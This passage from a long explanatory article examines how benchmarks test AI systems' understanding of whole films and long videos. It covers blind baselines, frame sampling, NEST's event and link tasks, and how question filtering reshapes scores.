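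Given only a film's title and year, Gemini scored 20 points above guessing and higher than it did with frames from the film, so choosing obscure films reduced the influence of prior knowledge but didn't remove it. Zaranis and colleagues conclude that the score with a synopsis was low because a summary contains too little of what the claims cover. A model might also call a claim false whenever the summary doesn't mention it, and so lose credit for the pair.

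Gemini did about equally well on claims about one scene and on claims that need several, which suggests that connecting distant scenes was not its main difficulty. Claims that need several scenes may have been no harder because evidence for a broad fact often recurs, as with NIST's whole-film questions. Claims about causes were hard to judge from frames alone, and subtitles helped more with these than with any other kind of claim.

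### Giving the model only the relevant frames

The frames may contribute so little because they contain little that the dialogue doesn't, or because the models fail to use them. Zaranis and colleagues tested these explanations on the 12% of pairs for which annotators had marked the part of the film that settles the claim. The models received the subtitles in both conditions, with frames spread evenly over the film in one and frames from only the marked part in the other.

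| Model | Frames from the whole film | Relevant frames only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4% | 74.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.8% | 52.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.5% | 53.4% |

With subtitles, all six models in the experiment improved, by 1.9 to 16.5 points. Without subtitles, five improved and one got worse. The pictures therefore contained useful information that the models had missed. There were only about a hundred pairs, so Gemini's gain of 14.6 points is about 15 pairs, but chance is unlikely to explain why the models agreed.

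Zaranis and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to find the relevant frames among so many others and to combine them with the dialogue. That is probably part of the explanation, but sparse sampling may also contribute. A model that receives 250 frames from an 88-minute film gets one every 21 seconds, so a short but decisive look between two characters may fall between frames. The model would then never receive the evidence, and a denser sample would help more than better reasoning.

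The experiment also makes the task easier because someone has already decided which moment is important, and deciding that is much of what a viewer does when watching a whole film. Each claim concerns a single scene, so the improvement doesn't show that a model would connect Wade's promise to his admission if it received both scenes.

A related limit of true-or-false claims is that they test only whether a system can recognise a correct account of the story once someone has written it. A model might leave Wade's uncertainty out of its description of the film but still judge both claims about it correctly. Questions that require written answers, like those in SF20K-Test, reveal less of the answer, but they still indicate which parts of the story matter.

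### The comprehension challenge

The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a looser but more demanding test in *The New Yorker* in 2014. He thought the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, rewarded evasive chatbots. In his alternative, which he called the comprehension challenge, a program would have to watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character in *Breaking Bad* considers having another killed.

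Marcus later included it in a $100,000 bet he offered Elon Musk in 2022 on whether artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029. One of his predictions was that AI would still be unable to watch a film and say accurately what was going on. Musk did not accept. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. For one task, a system must watch a mainstream film it has not encountered before, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise the film without spoilers or invented events. It must also answer questions about the characters' conflicts and motives.

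As of December 2026, neither deadline has passed. The outcome of the wager with Brundage won't necessarily show whether AI can follow a film, because either side could win regardless of the result on that one task.

The film task covers abilities that the benchmarks above barely test. None of them has a category for knowing when to laugh, and a summary requires a system to decide for itself what matters. A new film also guards against memorised plots better than an obscure old one, provided it is not an adaptation. Ghermi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse on popular films released after their training data ended, with some exceptions. Most of the exceptions, including *Dune: Part Two* and *Wicked*, were based on famous novels or older films, so the models could answer questions about them without having read about the new version.

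## Testing events and the links between them

A true-or-false claim puts part of the story into words for the system. Some researchers have tried to remove that help by testing whether a system can identify which events matter, who takes part in them, and how one leads to another.

### Graphs that include reasons

NIST's film graphs offered few ways to record motives, but an older dataset, *MovieGraphs* (Vicol, Tapaswi and colleagues, 2017), included them. It divided 51 films into 7,637 clips averaging 44 seconds, each covering one social situation, such as a robbery or a wedding. For each clip, an annotator drew a graph of the people in it, with their emotions, relationships and interactions. Annotators could also attach a reason to an interaction, for instance that a character apologises because he was late.

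Each annotator worked through a whole film, which helped keep the graphs of neighbouring clips consistent. The graphs also mark where a relationship starts or ends, such as a marriage starting at a wedding. Reading them in order shows how a character's feelings and relationships change during the film.

The tests built on these graphs cover only one clip at a time. In one test, a model had to write the reason for an interaction. It received the place, the situation, the characters' ages and genders, their relationship and the interaction itself, but nothing from earlier clips. If someone apologised for a lie told half an hour before, the model could only make a plausible guess. Ten crowdworkers rated the relevance of 100 of its reasons. At least six workers gave the same rating to 72 of the reasons, and they rated 11 of those very relevant and 10 partly relevant.

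Another test gives a better idea of why a system fails. The system was given a graph and had to find the matching clip among 1,527. Using the pictures alone, it ranked the right clip 59th at the median. When Vicol and colleagues supplied the identity of each character's face, the median rank improved to 10th. This is an oracle condition, in which a model receives information that it would normally have to extract. The improvement shows how much difficulty in recognising the characters limited performance on the larger task. Adding dialogue instead, with no help with the faces, improved the median rank from 59th to 5th.

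### Many labels on the same films

Huang and colleagues took a broader approach with MovieNet, a collection of 1,100 films. They labelled characters, scene boundaries, places, actions and camera movements because they believed that understanding a story depends on such elements. Each kind of label has its own benchmark. In 2020 the best systems had a mean average precision of 95.2% at detecting people and 76.0% at identifying them, but only 23.5% at tagging actions and 8.3% at tagging places.

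These benchmarks use the same set of films, but none requires a system to combine its answers from the others, so together they don't test understanding of a whole film. A system could identify Rose and Jack in *Titanic*, tag the deck and recognise a zoom without working out that Rose has given up a place in a lifeboat to stay with Jack.

One MovieNet task does concern the story. The system reads a paragraph from a synopsis and has to find the part of the film that the paragraph describes. These parts average about seven minutes. Adding information about the characters raised the share of paragraphs for which a system's first choice was correct from 5.2% to 18.5%. A method that also compared the order of events and the connections between characters reached 22.0%.

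The characters were useful, but this is weak evidence of comprehension. If a paragraph mentions Rose, Jack and the deck, a system may find the right part of the film by recognising two faces and a place, without knowing what Rose decided there or why.

### The four tasks in NEST

*NEST* (Asgarov, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by labelling events and the links between them across whole films. It has 1,005 films averaging 98 minutes, with about 103 narrative events in each. A narrative event is a development in the story, such as a betrayal, rather than a single physical movement.

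Take a film in which a man loses his job and, an hour later, his wife packs a suitcase, looks back from the doorway and walks out. NEST would test a model on this in four ways:

1. **Name the event.** The model receives the start and end times of the suitcase scene and has to say what happens in it. "Leave" is right, but "walk" is wrong because it describes only a movement.
2. **Locate the event.** The model receives a description of the wife leaving and has to say when it happens. Its answer counts if it falls within the right scene, out of about 160 in the film.
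3. **Fill in the roles.** Given the verb "leave" and a list of roles, the model has to say who left and what or whom she left.
4. **Classify a link.** The model receives descriptions of two events, here the job loss and the departure, and chooses how they are related.

The last question has six possible answers. A link is "causal" if the first event directly triggers the second, and "preconditioned" if the first makes the second possible without forcing it. It is "hierarchical" if one event is part of the other, "coreference" if both descriptions refer to the same event, and "temporal" if the events are related only by their order in time. The sixth answer is that the events are unrelated.

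Two attentive viewers could easily disagree about whether losing the job caused the departure or only set up the conditions for it. The same difficulty arises in a real film, *Caddo Lake*, where someone helps another character near minute 2 and a search takes place near minute 78. NEST labels the first event a precondition of the second. Of seven models, one gave the same label, three gave "causal" and three gave no link.

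### Where the labels come from

Language models produced most of NEST's labels from text. Asgarov and colleagues mainly used audio description, the narration for blind viewers, and supplemented it with scripts and plot summaries. The models extracted events and roles using PropBank, a catalogue of verbs and the roles that go with each one. Other language-model checks then removed events that the audio description or plot did not support, such as a "kill" event whose supposed victim survived according to the plot summary.

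Five people also annotated five films from scratch, with two working separately on each film. Each pair spent about eight hours combined per film, and the work cost about $600 in total. The annotators did not see the automatic labels, so their work provides an independent check.

Agreement was moderate. Asgarov and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was about 0.57 between two people and 0.50 between people and the automatic labels. The automatic labels were therefore almost as consistent with people as people were with each other, but people were not very consistent. When both annotators had linked a pair of events, they chose the same type of link only 41% of the time.

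### What the models scored

The table gives the best result on each task from the open-weight models not trained on NEST. It also gives results for a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-Omni that Asgarov and colleagues trained on NEST's labels, and for GPT-5, which they tested on ten films.

| Task | Best open-weight model | Trained on NEST | GPT-5, ten films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the event | 8.0% | 6.1% | 12.5% |
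| Locate the event | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Fill in the roles | 10.6% | 10.5% | 25.0% |
| Classify a link (F1) | 34.2% | 49.2% | 40.8% |

The open-weight results also come from small and varying samples, because many models could not process every film. The 10.6% for filling in roles, for instance, comes from five films. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on the same ten films as GPT-5, had an F1 of 21.1% for links. Both models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

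Many of the models also received very little of each film. Ovis2.5, which scored highest of the open-weight models at filling in roles, processes only eight frames at a time. When it had to locate an event among 160 scenes, it could receive frames from at most eight of them, and it never located the event. GPT-5 could receive more, about one frame per second, but still located only 2.5% of events.

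Asgarov and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on one frame every ten seconds. When they tested it at that rate, training raised its score for links by only 2.9 points, from 34.6% to 37.5%. The 49.2% for links is therefore less impressive than the 30-point rise from 19.1% before training suggests.

The F1 figure for links is also an average over six categories of very different size and difficulty. The trained model got every coreference link right, but the test had only 37 of them. Without the coreference and hierarchical categories, the model's average would be 29.6%, and it scored only 2.4% on purely temporal links.

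Links between events shown out of chronological order were harder still. On a separate set involving flashbacks, five of seven models had an F1 of zero. The other two, both versions of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 13.0% and 28.6%. Understanding a flashback requires distinguishing the order in which a film shows events from the order in which they happened, which these models mostly failed to do.

### What the errors reveal

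Asgarov and colleagues also classified the mistakes of five open-weight models. When the models failed to name an event, about a fifth of their answers described a physical movement, such as "walk" for a scene in which two people reconcile. Most of the rest named the wrong event. When the models failed to locate an event, they almost always chose the wrong scene rather than too wide a time range.

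Of the errors about roles, 97.6% concerned identity. In a scene from *American Psycho*, one model said a woman was the attacker, although both people present were men. Another answered "Christian Bale", the actor's name, when the task called for a description of the character. The second mistake matters less for following the story, because the name still identifies the right person.

The percentage is also hard to interpret because the error analysis has only two categories for roles, identity errors and missing answers. It shows that the models usually gave a wrong answer rather than none, but it doesn't separate cases where they confused two characters from cases where they described the right one badly.

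Stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes. *NarrativeTrack* (Ha, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow a person through changes of action, clothing and place. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.0% for the best open-weight model and 96% for people. But the clips averaged 55 seconds, so a model that does well on them may still lose track of a minor character who returns after an hour.

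The models may also have missed some links because they followed the prompt. Four of the five models answered "no relation" for more than 70% of the pairs labelled as related in NEST. Asgarov and colleagues describe this as excessive caution, but their prompt told the models to choose the weakest link that fitted the evidence, and to answer "no relation" if any uncertainty remained.

### What the low scores leave uncertain

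NEST's four tasks have no human score, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the models and how much from the labels. A scene may have several reasonable descriptions, and the test gives credit for the one that matches the label. A language model checks whether a different verb means the same thing, which helps with synonyms but not when the tested model picks another real event in the same scene.

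Other tests suggest that models follow films better than single-digit scores imply. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about 61 whole films. The best model scored 61.1%, while guessing would score about 25%. People scored 82.0% on a sample of the questions.

NEST's fixed list of verbs also limits what counts as an event. About 17% of the events that people identified had no exact match in the list, so annotators had to choose the nearest verb. The instructions for visual events also excluded internal states such as thinking, feeling and realising, so Logan's realisation in *Deadpool & Wolverine* that Wade misled him could not count as a visual event.

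One of the checks for invented events may have removed some real ones. It rejected a "betray" event because the audio description mentioned only a calm conversation between two people. The rejection may have been right for that film, but a betrayal often looks like a calm conversation.

Every event must also fit within a single scene, which excludes gradual changes, such as a timid character becoming ruthless over a film. Links can cross scenes, so NEST could record Wade's promise and his later admission as two events. But the closest labels for the link between them, probably "temporal" and "preconditioned", would not show that the admission undermines the promise.

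Asgarov and colleagues emphasise that related events in NEST are 32 minutes apart on average. This sounds like strong evidence that the benchmark tests long-range connections, but it follows almost entirely from the length of the films. A film with 103 events has

103 × 102 / 2 = 5,253

possible pairs, and NEST lists about 5,100 relations per film, which is nearly all of them. Two moments chosen at random from a 98-minute film are on average a third of its length apart, or about 33 minutes. In the films that people annotated by hand, they marked only about 50 links each. A distance calculated from those links would say more about how far apart connected events really are.

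### The case for diagnostic parts

Like the older benchmarks that Curtis and colleagues criticized, NEST divides comprehension into components, but its components come from the story. Naming a departure requires more abstraction than labelling someone as walking, and classifying a link between events can require information from two distant scenes.

As with older component tests, separate scores can help explain a wrong answer. Developers can then decide whether to improve character tracking, supply more of the film or train the model to reason about causes.

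Asgarov and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly to find and identify events, and do better at relating events that someone has already described. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it, because random guesses are right much more often when relating events than when finding them. Guessing one scene out of 160 would be right 0.6% of the time, and the best localisation score is about nine times that. Guessing among six types of link would be right about 17% of the time, and the best F1 without training on NEST is about twice that.

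The link task also describes both events to the model in words. A reader who knows only that a fight took place and that someone later mourned could guess that the fight caused the mourning. Asgarov and colleagues report no blind baseline for links, so part of the score may come from such guesses.

NEST scores its four tasks separately, so its results don't show which weakness matters most. To find that out, researchers need to measure how each component affects performance on the whole task. Vicol and colleagues did this on a small scale when they supplied the characters' true identities and measured the effect on finding the right clip. A similar experiment on NEST could have a model find and link events by itself, then repeat the test with the correct names, roles or scenes supplied. Whichever of these improved the result most would point to the main obstacle.

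Even when one benchmark contains both kinds of test, a low score on a part can be misleading. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests dialogue skills and includes plot questions, using narrative clips of up to five minutes, 238 of which appear in both tests. Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.7% of the multiple-choice plot questions correctly. It was fairly good at marking when people spoke (68.3% overlap with the correct times) but poor at drawing a box around the speaker's face (7.7% overlap with the correct box).

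Gemini may have succeeded on the plot questions despite the 7.7% result because it could identify the speaker from the voice or the dialogue but was poor at giving coordinates for a face. Many of the questions may also have been answerable without knowing who said what. A diagnostic part therefore needs to test something that the larger task depends on, in a form that doesn't add an unrelated difficulty.

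### Writing the events in between

*From Cause to Effect* (Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev, 2026) introduces a task that requires several of these skills at once. The model receives a video, an opening event and a final event, and must write the chain of events that connects them. In one example, the chain starts with someone taking a selfie and ends with a hiking stick hitting a groundhog.

The model has to select which events belong in the chain, so it can't succeed by describing everything in the video. A small language model then reads the chain, without the video, and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about what happened in between. If the chain omits an important cause, the small model shouldn't be able to answer. People who read the reference chains answered 94.2% of a sample of the questions correctly, so the questions are mostly sound.

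The hardest version uses 20 silent animated films, so models can't rely on dialogue, as they often do. GPT-5.4-mini's chains led to correct answers on 23.4% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's on 22.6%. A model that saw only the opening and final events answered 11.6% correctly. Scores can fall below the 20% expected from guessing among five options because one option is that the chain doesn't settle the question.

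Both of the leading models are smaller versions of their families, and the study has no human score for writing the chains, so the results don't show how close the best models come to people. Telling every model how many events to write also made the task easier. The task still tests whether a model can choose the relevant events and combine them into an explanation, which NEST's separate scores don't measure. The chains in the silent films cover an average of 97 seconds, which is long enough for a short incident but much too short for most of the plot of a feature film.

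## Why a long video does not guarantee a test of the whole story

TimeScope, a benchmark for long videos, includes a question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. The answer is that she takes notes. Song and colleagues found this question, with the same six options, attached to both a three-minute video and an hour-long one. A system has twenty times as much footage to search in the longer video, but it doesn't need to understand any more of that footage to answer the question.

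NIST's recent excerpts of six minutes or less are too short for most plots, so longer videos are an obvious next step. They make a test of the whole story possible but don't guarantee one, because a question may still be answerable without following the story. One moment may be enough to answer it, as with the girl and her coffee. The subtitles may also contain the answer, or the wording of the options may give it away.

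### The temporal certificate

*EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, 2023) proposed measuring how much of a video a question depends on by the length of the question's temporal certificate. The certificate is the shortest set of video segments that a person must watch to confirm that an answer is right, and its length is the total length of those segments.

Suppose an hour-long video shows a wedding, and the question is what colour tie the best man wears during his speech. Five seconds of the speech are enough to confirm that the tie is green, so the certificate covers

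5 / 3,600 = 0.14%

of the video. Someone could delete the other 59 minutes and 55 seconds without changing the answer.

To judge whether Logan was right to believe Wade's promise in *Deadpool & Wolverine*, a viewer needs to see Wade's assurance at minute 35, his admission at minute 61 and the agency's refusal at minute 112. If these moments last 20, 15 and 25 seconds, the certificate is only a minute long, but its segments are spread over 77 minutes and none is enough alone. What a viewer must do to answer a question therefore depends on the number of segments and the distance between them, as well as the length of the certificate.

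EgoSchema has more than 5,000 questions about three-minute clips from cameras worn during everyday activities. Its median certificate is about 100 seconds long, 5.7 times as long as in the dataset with the next-longest certificates that Mangalam and colleagues measured. Certificates in the remaining datasets were roughly one to ten seconds long.

A certificate describes what a person needs to confirm an answer, but a model may need much less to guess it. Song and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, on EgoSchema, where random guessing would score 20%. The model scored 57% from the question and options alone, 63% with one frame and 78% with 32 frames. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, also scored 78% with 32 frames. It scored 70% with frames from only the first half of each clip and 74% with frames from only the second half. Each half lasts 90 seconds, which is less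 than the median certificate.

### What the widely used tests ask

Five sets of questions appear often in evaluations of long-video models:

- *Video-MME* (2024) has 2,700 questions about 900 online videos, which last from 11 seconds to an hour. Some ask about objects or actions, and others about the point of the whole video.
- *LongVideoBench* (2024) uses videos of up to an hour. A typical question describes a particular moment and asks about something in it or related to it.
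- *LVBench* (2024) has 1,549 questions about videos that average more than an hour. Many require a system to find a specific detail or event.
- *MLVU* (2024) combines nine tasks, including answering plot questions, counting actions, and finding a short clip that the researchers inserted into a longer video.
- *HourVideo* (2024) uses first-person recordings of 20 minutes to two hours. Its questions cover what the wearer did, where things were and how to get from one place to another.

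Only some of these questions concern a story. The MLVU questions about inserted clips most clearly do not, because those clips are unrelated to the rest of the video.

The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on four of these sets and on two others, ALLVB and HLV-1K. For the "no video" column, the model received only the question and options. For the last two columns, it also received frames spread evenly over the video, but no sound or subtitles.

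| Test | Guessing | No video | 32 frames | Up to 600 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLVB | 20% | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| HLV-1K | 25% | 67% | 68% | 76% |
| MLVU | 25% | 57% | 75% | 87% |
| LongVideoBench | 21% | 53% | 75% | 80% |
| LVBench | 25% | 37% | 57% | 75% |
| HourVideo | 20% | 23% | 25% | 23% |

HLV-1K consists of hour-long videos, yet seeing 32 frames raised Claude's score by only one point over its score from the text alone. On ALLVB, the frames did not raise its score at all. A developer who saw only the 73% score could not tell how little the frames contributed.

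Claude could barely answer HourVideo's questions with or without the video, so its low score without the video is weak evidence that the questions resist shortcuts. People can answer them. When Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues introduced the benchmark, human experts scored 85.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37.3%. Claude may have struggled partly because 600 frames from a two-hour recording are 12 seconds apart.

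### Why more frames help

LVBench looks like a better test, since Claude's score rose 38 points when it was given the video and kept rising as it received more frames. Song and colleagues found that extra frames raised scores by at least five points on 18 of the 30 sets whose videos average five minutes or more, and scores on nine were still rising at 600 frames.

It is tempting to read such gains as evidence that the questions require a grasp of the whole video. But a question about a single moment would produce them too. With 32 frames from an hour-long video, there is one frame every 112.5 seconds. The chance that one of them falls within a particular five-second moment is

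5 / 112.5 = 4.4%

Sampling 600 frames gives one every six seconds and raises the chance to 83%. A model that could only describe individual frames would do much better on the question about the best man's tie.

Accuracy on shortened videos is also hard to interpret because it includes every point the models could have earned without watching anything. Song and colleagues gave models a random continuous tenth of each video and found that they kept a median of 78% of their original accuracy across 51 benchmarks. On Video-MME, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 75% of its accuracy, scoring 70% with the full video and about 53% with the tenth. It scored 52% with no video, so the tenth added almost nothing.

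Video-MME's questions may still not require the whole video. If five seconds are enough to answer a question, a randomly chosen tenth of the video will usually miss them. To find out whether a question requires the whole video or only a short moment, researchers would have to supply that moment alone and check whether it was enough.

### Video-MME and its second version

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) usually offers eight options instead of four, so guessing scores about 13% instead of 25%. The next table compares the two versions, again using Claude Opus 5. For the captions row, another model described each of 32 frames in one sentence without seeing the question, and Claude read the descriptions in order.

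| What Claude received | Video-MME | Video-MME-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 57% | 29% |
| One frame | 57% | 28% |
| Captions of 32 frames | 65% | 35% |
| 32 frames | 81% | 46% |
| Up to 600 frames | 85% | 60% |

Video-MME-v2 is clearly harder than Video-MME to answer without the video, though some of the fall in scores comes from its extra answer options, which make guessing less successful. Subtracting the guessing score from each result corrects for this. On Video-MME, Claude scored 32 points above guessing with text alone and 60 points above with up to 600 frames, so its margin with text alone was just over half its margin with the video. On Video-MME-v2, it was about a third.

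The result also depends on which model is tested. Without the video, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 52% on Video-MME but 19% on Video-MME-v2, six points above chance. Testing the new version with Gemini alone would have suggested that the wording of its questions revealed very little about the answers.

Video-MME-v2 ranks below the original in the audit. Song and colleagues used Gemini's score with 32 frames as the reference for both versions. On Video-MME-v2, Claude came within five points of that score with only the captions, which the audit counts as breaking the benchmark. On the original, no model came that close until it received frames in the wrong order or from only part of the video. But Gemini's reference score on the new version was 36%, ten points below Claude's with the same number of frames. Video-MME-v2 broke early partly because Gemini's reference score was so low, so the raw scores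 are a better guide to which version leaks more.

Of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before a model had seen any of the video, compared with 19% of those released up to 2024. Song and colleagues suggest that one cause is that researchers now use language models to write questions, which can leave patterns in the wording. In one set of sports-coaching questions, an item offers five pieces of advice as options. The correct one is the only one that says "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that doesn't give a reason.

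None of these blind scores includes subtitles, so they probably understate how many questions a model could answer without seeing the video. When Zaranis and colleagues tested Gemini on claims about films, it got most of the way to its full score with subtitles alone. A question that can be answered from one line of dialogue, like one that can be answered from a single frame, does not test understanding of the whole story.

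### Whether it matters which frames a model sees

Ok and Lee (2026), in *TEMPCORE*, looked for questions that depend on seeing the right part of the video. They used six benchmarks, including EgoSchema, MLVU, LongVideoBench and Video-MME, and eight small vision-language models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each question:

1. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, rated every frame by how well it fitted the question and its correct answer.
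2. The eight models answered using 32 of the best-matching frames.
3. They answered again using 32 of the worst-matching frames.

The question's sensitivity is the difference between the shares of models that answered correctly. If six were right with the best frames and two with the worst, it would be

6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5

Ok and Lee counted a question as sensitive if this exceeded 0.15, so the better frames had to help at least two more models than they hurt.

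Few questions qualified. The share ranged from 5.6% on MVBench, a set of short clips, to 36% on MLVU. It was about 19% on EgoSchema, 20% on LongVideoBench and 30% on Video-MME. Depending on the benchmark, only 5.5% to 31% of all questions both qualified and depended on vision. Ok and Lee call these questions temporally sensitive.

The method measures less than its name suggests. The question about the best man's tie could easily qualify, since a model that saw only frames of the dancing would have to guess. A question about two people's lasting friendship might not, because almost any selection of frames could include them laughing together. If a question is too hard for all eight models, they fail with both selections, and the question's sensitivity is zero. Ok and Lee describe sensitivity to the choice of frames as a necessary condition for temporal reasoning, but the last two cases suggest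 it isn't necessary.

The results show that, on many questions, finding the right moment doesn't improve a small model's score. We can't tell from them how many of the remaining questions require the model to connect several moments.

In another experiment, they divided each video into windows of 32 consecutive frames, or about three seconds at the ten frames per second they extracted. They tried up to 50 windows per question and counted the question as solved if any window led to the right answer. This raised the models' average from 46.4% with evenly spaced frames to 73.9% on Video-MME, and from 51.5% to 77.3% on MLVU.

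A model with 50 attempts at a four-option question has many chances to guess correctly, so the result may not mean that three seconds is enough for most of Video-MME. Ok and Lee acknowledge that this method may inflate the gap. It would be fairer to fix the window in advance, as Zaranis and colleagues did by having annotators mark the relevant part of a film.

### Specialist questions and single frames

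A model can also use prior knowledge in place of the video. In *VideoKR*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) manually checked existing benchmarks on subjects such as science and medicine, and found many questions that required little understanding of the video. A model that has read enough chemistry can often predict what will happen next in a familiar experiment from a single frame, and one that has read a plot summary can answer questions about a famous film without watching it.

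For their own test set, VideoKR, Fu and colleagues tested questions on several models given only one frame per video, and had experts write new questions for the videos whose questions proved too easy. The audit by Song and colleagues gives some idea of how well this worked. Claude Opus 5 scored 79% with one frame and 90% with 32 on MMVU, an older set of specialist questions, compared with 43% and 67% on VideoKR. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the one-frame score was 84% of the 32-frame score on MMVU and 55% on VideoKR.

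That is a real improvement, but a model could still get more than half the available credit from one frame. Buch and colleagues found the same weakness in 2022 with far less capable models, and better models can infer more from a still image.

### How far the tests rank models alike

Shortcuts would matter less to someone choosing between models if every benchmark put the models in the same order. Song and colleagues compared each benchmark's ranking with a ranking based on a few questions from each of the other benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is

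(pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that agreements and disagreements cancel out.

The median tau across benchmarks was 0.30, which means the two rankings agreed on 65% of model pairs if there were no ties. The median was 0.22 when Song and colleagues ranked the models by how many points they gained from the video instead of by accuracy.

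This agreement is much weaker than the similarity that Desai and colleagues found among language benchmarks, but its weakness may be mostly due to noise. The comparison covered at most ten models, and the median benchmark contributed only 54 questions. In Song and colleagues' own set, agreement based on video gain rose from 0.34 with 105 questions to 0.56 with 840. These figures are not enough to conclude that long-video benchmarks measure unrelated abilities, or that one can stand in for another.

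### Filtering and what it selects

The most common remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer without the video. But a filter based on a single attempt also removes good questions that a model answers correctly by chance. With four options per question, guessing would remove about a quarter of the benchmark even if every question required the video.

When Fu and colleagues built a training set, they removed a question only if two models both answered it correctly from the text and four random frames. If both models guessed independently among four options, they would both be correct one time in 16. Even after this filtering, experts who checked 800 of the finished examples flagged 52 that might not need the video.

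Song and colleagues filtered far more severely. They removed every question that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the options, the text or one frame, and every question that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B could answer from 32 frames, whether shuffled or in order. These filters eliminated 76% of the distinct questions, leaving 530 of 2,698 from Video-MME and 1,662 of 2,910 from Video-MME-v2. They then chose 840 of the hardest remaining questions for a new benchmark, also called Video-Index.

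Removing the questions that Qwen3-VL-2B answered correctly when it saw the frames in order does more than eliminate shortcuts. If a small model answers correctly by properly watching a clip, the question works as intended. Discarding it makes the benchmark harder but not a more valid test of understanding.

The filtering strongly affected scores on the finished benchmark. Guessing would score 29.7%, but the nine open-weight models scored between 9.4% and 19.0% because the filters had kept questions on which similar models tended to choose a wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B ranked fourth of ten models on an unfiltered sample but ninth on the filtered set, because the researchers had used its correct answers to decide which questions to remove.

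Difficult questions are also more likely to have the wrong answer marked as correct. Song and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check their first selection of 840 questions against the video, and they replaced 205 because it judged that the frames contradicted the marked answer. The final set still includes 219 questions about longer videos for which Claude could neither confirm nor rule out the marked answer. Claude was also one of the models they later tested, so using it to check the questions may have favoured it.

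The questions that survive such a process may have little to do with stories. The largest source in the final set is S-EMBER, with 109 questions. One of them uses about five minutes of footage from a camera worn by a shopper in a furniture store. The system has to count the price tags that the shopper touches after shutting a drawer. Every system with a reported result on this question got it wrong. Another question in the set uses footage of a butterfly leaving its cocoon, played in reverse. All nine open-weight models described the events in their normal order, as did Claude when it received a fixed set of frames. Both questions test close attention, and the second also tests whether a system recognizes the direction of time, but a person could follow the story of a film without being able to count price tags.

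Human volunteers scored 55.0% on Video-Index, while GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could choose frames and zoom in, scored 79.3%. The questions that small models failed were therefore not easy for people either, which suggests that the models didn't fail for lack of ordinary comprehension.

A filter that removes questions a model can answer without the video could make a test of stories worse. People in films often do what a sensible viewer would expect, so a test of the plot can fairly ask why a mother comforts her crying child. A model could probably guess the answer, so the filter would remove the question. The remaining questions would favour surprising motives and odd details, and a system that understood most of a story could still do badly.

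### Grouped questions and written answers

Grouping questions keeps the predictable ones but makes it harder to profit from guessing. As with the paired claims in Movie Facts and Fibs, a system gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. If it could answer 57% of questions blind, as Claude could on Video-MME, and its successes were independent, it would get all four questions in a group right only

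0.57⁴ = 11%

of the time. The cost is that honest mistakes multiply too: a system that was right on 85% of single questions would earn credit for only 52% of the groups. And if one clue gives away all four answers, grouping them doesn't help.

A benchmark can keep a question's wording from giving away the answer by pairing the question with two similar videos that have different answers. NaturalBench does this with still images, and the approach seems to carry over to video. Without seeing the video, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% on NaturalBench-Video and 50% on Vinoground, where guessing would score 50%. With 32 frames, it scored 81% and 86%. But matching pairs of films are much harder to find or make than matching pairs of short clips. Movie Facts and Fibs avoids this difficulty by using different claims about the same film.

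VideoEval-Pro uses short written answers so that the wording of answer options can't provide clues. A system can still rely on background knowledge of the subject, and someone has to decide which answers are right. If a language model does the grading, the score may depend on which model is used, as it did for captions.

These remedies make questions harder to answer without the video, but they don't make a question depend on more of it. "What colour was the best man's tie?" could pass a blind filter, belong to a group of questions and require a written answer, yet five seconds of the wedding would still be enough to answer it. To find out whether a test depends on the whole story, researchers have to vary how much of the story the system can use, as Ghermi and colleagues did with short films. For hour-long videos, they would also need to give the system the best single moment for each question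 and count how many questions it still couldn't answer.

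## Whether component skills add up to following a story

Component tests that leave out the story could still be a good guide to comprehension if good components reliably led to comprehension. Models that score well on component tests might also score well on tests of following a story, or a language model might be able to work out the plot from the captions, names and speech that components extract from a film.

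### A clip model on longer videos

Wu and Krähenbühl tested how scores on short clips relate to scores on long videos by running SlowFast, a network built for short clips, on their long-form tasks. SlowFast was trained on AVA and a later version of Kinetics. They compared it with two models that relate moments across a whole video. VideoBERT relates frames, and their own Object Transformer relates the people and objects that a detector finds. The table shows accuracy on seven of the nine tasks. The other two were predicting a video's YouTube views and likes.

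| Task | Short-clip model | VideoBERT | Object Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between characters | 52.4% | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| Speaking style | 35.8% | 37.9% | 39.4% |
| Place | 54.7% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Director | 44.9% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Genre | 53.0% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| Writer | 36.3% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Release year | 52.5% | 36.1% | 39.1% |

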